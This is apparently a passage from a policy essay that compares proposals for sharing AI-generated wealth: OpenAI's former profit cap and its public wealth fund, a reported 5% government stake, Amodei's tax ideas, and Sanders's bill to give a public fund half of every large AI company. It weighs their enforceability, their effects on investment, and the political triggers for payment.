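OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received an ordinary stake of about 26%. That stake may well be worth more than the nonprofit's original claim if OpenAI becomes only a very successful company. But the cap was meant for enormous profits, and if OpenAI makes them, the nonprofit could get much less than under the original terms.

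In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reports that all of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and the company has committed to matching their donations. This money could arrive much sooner than anything from a Windfall Clause, but the donors choose the causes, and the public has no legal claim to any of it.

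### Amodei's taxes

Amodei does not expect private giving to be enough. In the same essay he called for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies, and warned the world's billionaires that opposing a well-designed tax would leave them with "a bad version designed by a mob". Earl Grey made much the same argument for reform in the 1830s. The argument leaves open who decides which version is good. Amodei thinks data-centre bans and badly designed wealth taxes would not address people's real concerns, but he gives no rate for a tax of his own.

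Amodei's proposals became more specific in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests starting with measures to slow job losses, such as tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. It also suggests wage insurance, which would pay people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. Someone who went from earning $80,000 to $60,000 would receive up to $20,000 a year, but someone who found no work would get nothing from it. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, the government could pay a basic income out of taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains.

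These taxes would be easy to enforce, because governments already have tax inspectors and courts. Their weak point is the trigger for long-term support, which Amodei would begin if job losses turned out to be "large" and "lasting". He doesn't define either word or say who would decide. A tax on profits might also raise little at first. In January 2026 Anthropic and most other companies that only built AI models were losing a lot of money, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic had told investors it expected to break even by the end of 2028.

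A basic income would also be easy for a later government to cut. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that Americans have no property right to future Social Security benefits. Congress can therefore reduce even benefits that people have spent their working lives paying for, and it could probably do the same to a basic income.

### OpenAI's fund and the 5% stake

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper proposing a public wealth fund, partly financed by AI companies, that would give every citizen a stake in the growth of AI. It also suggested a 32-hour working week without loss of pay, taxes on automation, and support that would start automatically when AI disrupted the economy. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the paper a starting point, not a prescription. By 9 June the company had received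 more than 400 responses and stopped accepting new ones, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

The paper did not commit OpenAI to paying anything. Critics quoted in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) called its ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Their suspicion is understandable, since a company can delay regulation by discussing a more distant and ambitious reform.

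The talks about giving the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI are more concrete. OpenAI first raised the idea of a government stake with the White House more than a year before the 5% figure became public in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). President Donald Trump said such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing". According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), his administration already owns shares in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing firms, often acquired in exchange for federal money that originally came without that condition. In July a person familiar with the OpenAI talks called them very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and neither side had published any terms.

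At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. If it paid out 5% of its value every year, each person would get about $6 a year. Even if OpenAI became ten times as valuable, the yearly payment would be about $63. The stake might set a useful precedent, but the payments would be far too small to live on.

### Half of every large AI company

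Sanders introduced his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robots. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public fund, which would then own half the company. Companies with other lines of business, such as advertising or retail, would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.

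A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors of each company as those votes allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. They could not own AI shares or work for an AI company for five years after leaving. With half the votes, the commission could block a decision that needed a majority, but could not pass one if every other shareholder opposed it.

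The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would provide more than $1,000 per person. That comes to $350 billion a year, which Sanders expects to come from dividends. Because the fund would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends to all their shareholders. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable, and the fund could not sell shares to make up the difference. The first payments would therefore probably be much smaller than $1,000.

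Even when the dividends arrived, citizens would have no right to them. The bill only authorises Congress to spend the 5%, so Congress would still have to vote for the money every year and decide how to split it between cash payments and things like housing and health care. Alaska's dividend has the same weakness. A later Congress could also repeal the law and sell the shares.

The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. But Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have made it easier for presidents to fire officials with this kind of protection. A new president might therefore be able to replace the commissioners and gain influence over half the votes in every large AI company.

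BillTrack50 (2026) lists Sanders as the only sponsor, and the last action it records is the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

Owners would receive nothing in return under Sanders's bill, so it is a tax rather than a bargain. That need not make it less durable, since Michael McFaul found that clear victories often produced more stable democracies than balanced deals did. The bill also draws on the industry's earlier offers, quoting OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk in support of sharing the wealth, although none of them proposed giving up half their shares.

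### Property, investment and relocation

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that the new shares would dilute existing owners' stakes, and that the bill would override company rules requiring shareholders or directors to approve new shares. Sanders answers that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge, often without permission or payment. This is a reasonable argument for some public share, but it doesn't explain why the share should be half. It also applies much better to companies that train models than to makers of chips and robots, which would pay the same tax.

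Many of the owners are ordinary savers, most of whom would probably come out ahead. A $7 trillion fund is worth about $20,600 per American. Someone who holds $10,000 of the taxed shares would lose $5,000 and gain an interest in the fund worth about four times that. On paper, only people with more than about $41,000 in these companies would lose. But owners would be exchanging shares, which they can sell, for a payment that depends on Congress.

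The effect on investment is a stronger objection. A one-time tax on existing shares need not discourage new investment if people believe it will never happen again. But the bill also requires companies to match every later share issue with free shares for the fund. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the tax, and raises $10 billion for a data centre by selling new shares. If the project adds exactly $10 billion to the company's value, the results are as follows:

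| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Public fund** | $50 billion | $55 billion |
| **New investors** | – | $10 billion |
| **Original private owners** | $50 billion | $45 billion |

The original owners lose $5 billion on a project that should have broken even. They gain only if each dollar raised adds more than two dollars to the company's value. The company could avoid this by borrowing or by reinvesting its profits, but young AI companies often have no profits and can't borrow cheaply. Congress could remove most of the problem by exempting shares sold to raise new money, although the public's stake would then gradually fall below half.

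The $200 million threshold creates a similar problem. A start-up with $199 million in AI sales would keep all its shares, while one with $201 million would have to give the fund a half stake. Some founders would keep their companies small or sell to a larger company that had already given the fund its stake.

The bill tries to stop companies from escaping it by moving abroad. It would treat a relocated company as American if, for example, its former shareholders still owned most of it, with an exception for companies that do substantial business in their new country. This would make it hard for an existing company to relocate only on paper, but it would do less to stop researchers and investors from starting new ones abroad.

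*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* discusses ways to limit relocation. A government could base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in the country. It could also tax land and electricity, which data centres need wherever they are. But natural resources earn less than 5% of national income, so such taxes may not raise enough.

### Would a government shareholder be too lenient?

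Axios notes that if the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in deciding whether to restrict a new OpenAI model's release. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* adds that a stake would make a government rescue more likely if OpenAI ran into financial trouble. OpenAI might therefore get back more than the $43 billion it would give away.

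Governments already have a similar conflict of interest, because they tax company profits. At the federal rate of 21%, the American government collects more from each dollar of taxable profit than it would from a 5% stake. But unlike a general tax, a stake in one company gives officials a reason to favour it over its rivals. Taking the same percentage stake in every AI company would avoid that problem.

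With a larger stake, the government would be more tempted to go easy on the whole industry. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, the government would lose about $4 billion on a 5% stake in OpenAI, while Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion. The fund's yearly payment to each person would eventually fall by about $100, so voters as well as officials would have a reason to oppose the rule.

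Sanders intends the opposite. The bill requires the fund's directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment, even at the expense of profits, and forbids the fund from rescuing failing AI companies. The commission would also have to publish its votes. These protections are sensible, but "financial solvency" is also a goal, and commissioners would have to choose between solvency and safety whenever a safety measure was expensive.

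American Action Forum also worries about one shareholder sitting on the boards of competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the companies' business decisions, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the fund's directors have the same instructions. If competition weakened, higher profits would increase the dividend, but citizens would pay for part of it through higher prices. A government that mainly wants the income could reduce these problems by holding non-voting shares, and could leave safety to a regulator with no role in managing the fund.

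### Taxing the right thing

The September 2026 paper on redistributive policies also compares how well different schemes would reduce inequality. In its model, once AI can do all the essential work, chips, data centres and robots become the bottleneck because software is easy to copy. The owners of this hardware then eventually receive nearly all income.

A tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax, could reduce inequality at first but would matter less and less. Suppose software earns 20 and hardware 40 today, and software later earns 10 and hardware 900. A 20% tax on software would raise 4 and then 2, while the same tax on hardware would raise 8 and then 180. (The numbers are invented, because the paper predicts only the direction of each effect.)

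| Policy | Effect on inequality of ownership | Long-run effect on inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| **Universal basic capital** | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| **Basic income from taxes on capital, or from selling permits to build chips and robots** | None | Reduces it |
| **Basic income from taxes on energy, land or consumption** | None | Reduces it, less reliably |
| **Basic income from a token tax** | None | None |

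By this reasoning, Sanders was right to include chips, data centres and robots, whether or not half is the right share to take. A stake in OpenAI alone could be in the wrong part of the industry, unless OpenAI owned much of the hardware it used.

Basic capital grows automatically with the value of the machines. A basic income keeps up only if the law ties it to income from capital, and the paper predicts that owners will lobby for slower increases. But basic capital works only if people can't sell or accumulate the shares. When Taiwan's landlords received shares in state companies, established families soon bought up the shares.

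Citizens could also use a basic income to buy shares themselves, but Trammell and Ho suggest reasons for the state to provide them: people might save too little or invest badly, widespread ownership protects everyone from a few very powerful owners, and a large fund can invest more cheaply and vote more effectively than individuals can. The American constitution also requires the government to compensate people when it takes their property, which now protects the owners of AI companies and would protect citizens' shares too if they held them outright. No other proposal here would protect the public as well against a change of government.

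### Who would the companies be making a deal with?

The political scientist Andy Hall thinks it is too early for AI companies to propose settlements. In Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, written in May 2026, Hall argues that major American social contracts came out of conflict. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, designed the New Deal in the 1930s under pressure from strikes and populist movements. AI companies are making offers before the people affected have organised or decided what they want, so nobody can accept on their behalf. Hall also expects the offers to look far too small once large job losses begin and people demand bans on AI in whole industries or a say over automation at work.

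Polls suggest that most Americans are not yet thinking about such a deal. In an April 2026 Fox News poll that let people name any issue as the most important, at most 1% named AI. Democrats and Republicans both support regulating AI when asked in broad terms, but Democrats favour specific economic interventions more than Republicans do.

Hall predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI. He admits the figure is arbitrary, but past elections suggest that the president's party loses about a point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. Until then, he wants companies and governments to measure AI's effect on jobs and prepare policies that start automatically. A law could, for instance, require AI companies to share profits and compensate displaced workers only after unemployment passed a set level.

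Part of this argument looks weaker than it did in May. Sanders's bill appeared a month later, and voters rejected data centres in November without any jump in unemployment. Hall is inclined to attribute the opposition to people not wanting data centres nearby, while Amodei sees it largely as an expression of wider economic fears. Both explanations could be true. But Hall is right that a company can't create a binding settlement by publishing a plan. Elected legislators can negotiate for the public, as party leaders did in Spain, and the companies' proposals would mean more if they were offers to Congress that specified amounts.

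Waiting for the public to organise is also risky, because workers may have less to bargain with once companies no longer need them. Trammell and Ho warn that fewer options may eventually be politically feasible, even as technology creates new ones. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI may change completely, and thinks policymakers are unusually open to action now.

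Hall's automatic triggers are probably the best compromise, but they are also a kind of early settlement, because the parties have to agree on the threshold and the payment before the job losses come, while the public still has enough influence to get good terms.

Unemployment would be a poor trigger on its own. The unemployment rate includes only people who are looking for work, so it can stay low while others stop looking. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to concentrate wealth without causing mass unemployment, so payments that depended on mass unemployment might never begin. Workers' share of national income would be a better measure, perhaps combined with the share of adults in work. Government statisticians should produce the figures, since AI companies would owe money if they crossed the threshold.

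### The offers compared

| | What owners give, and whether they can take it back | What owners get | Who enforces it | What triggers payment | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Windfall Clause** | Part of any extreme profits; binding only on companies that sign | Goodwill | Courts, if the recipient sues | Profits above a set share of world output | Should continue as a private contract |
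| **Amodei's taxes** | A share of profits or capital gains, at no stated rate; they could lobby to lower it | A tax they helped to shape, and perhaps less public anger | Tax authorities | Large and lasting job losses, not yet defined | A new majority could repeal it |
| **OpenAI's public wealth fund** | Contributions of no stated size; nothing is binding yet | Influence over the design | Nobody yet | Not settled | Depends on a law nobody has written |
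| **OpenAI's 5% stake** | Shares worth about $43 billion; hard to take back once transferred | Possibly gentler regulation or a rescue | The government, as a small shareholder | Dividends, if OpenAI pays any | A new government could sell the shares |
| **Sanders's bill** | Half of all shares, including later issues; only Congress could return them | Nothing | A commission with half the votes | Company dividends and a yearly vote in Congress | A new Congress could stop payments or repeal the law |
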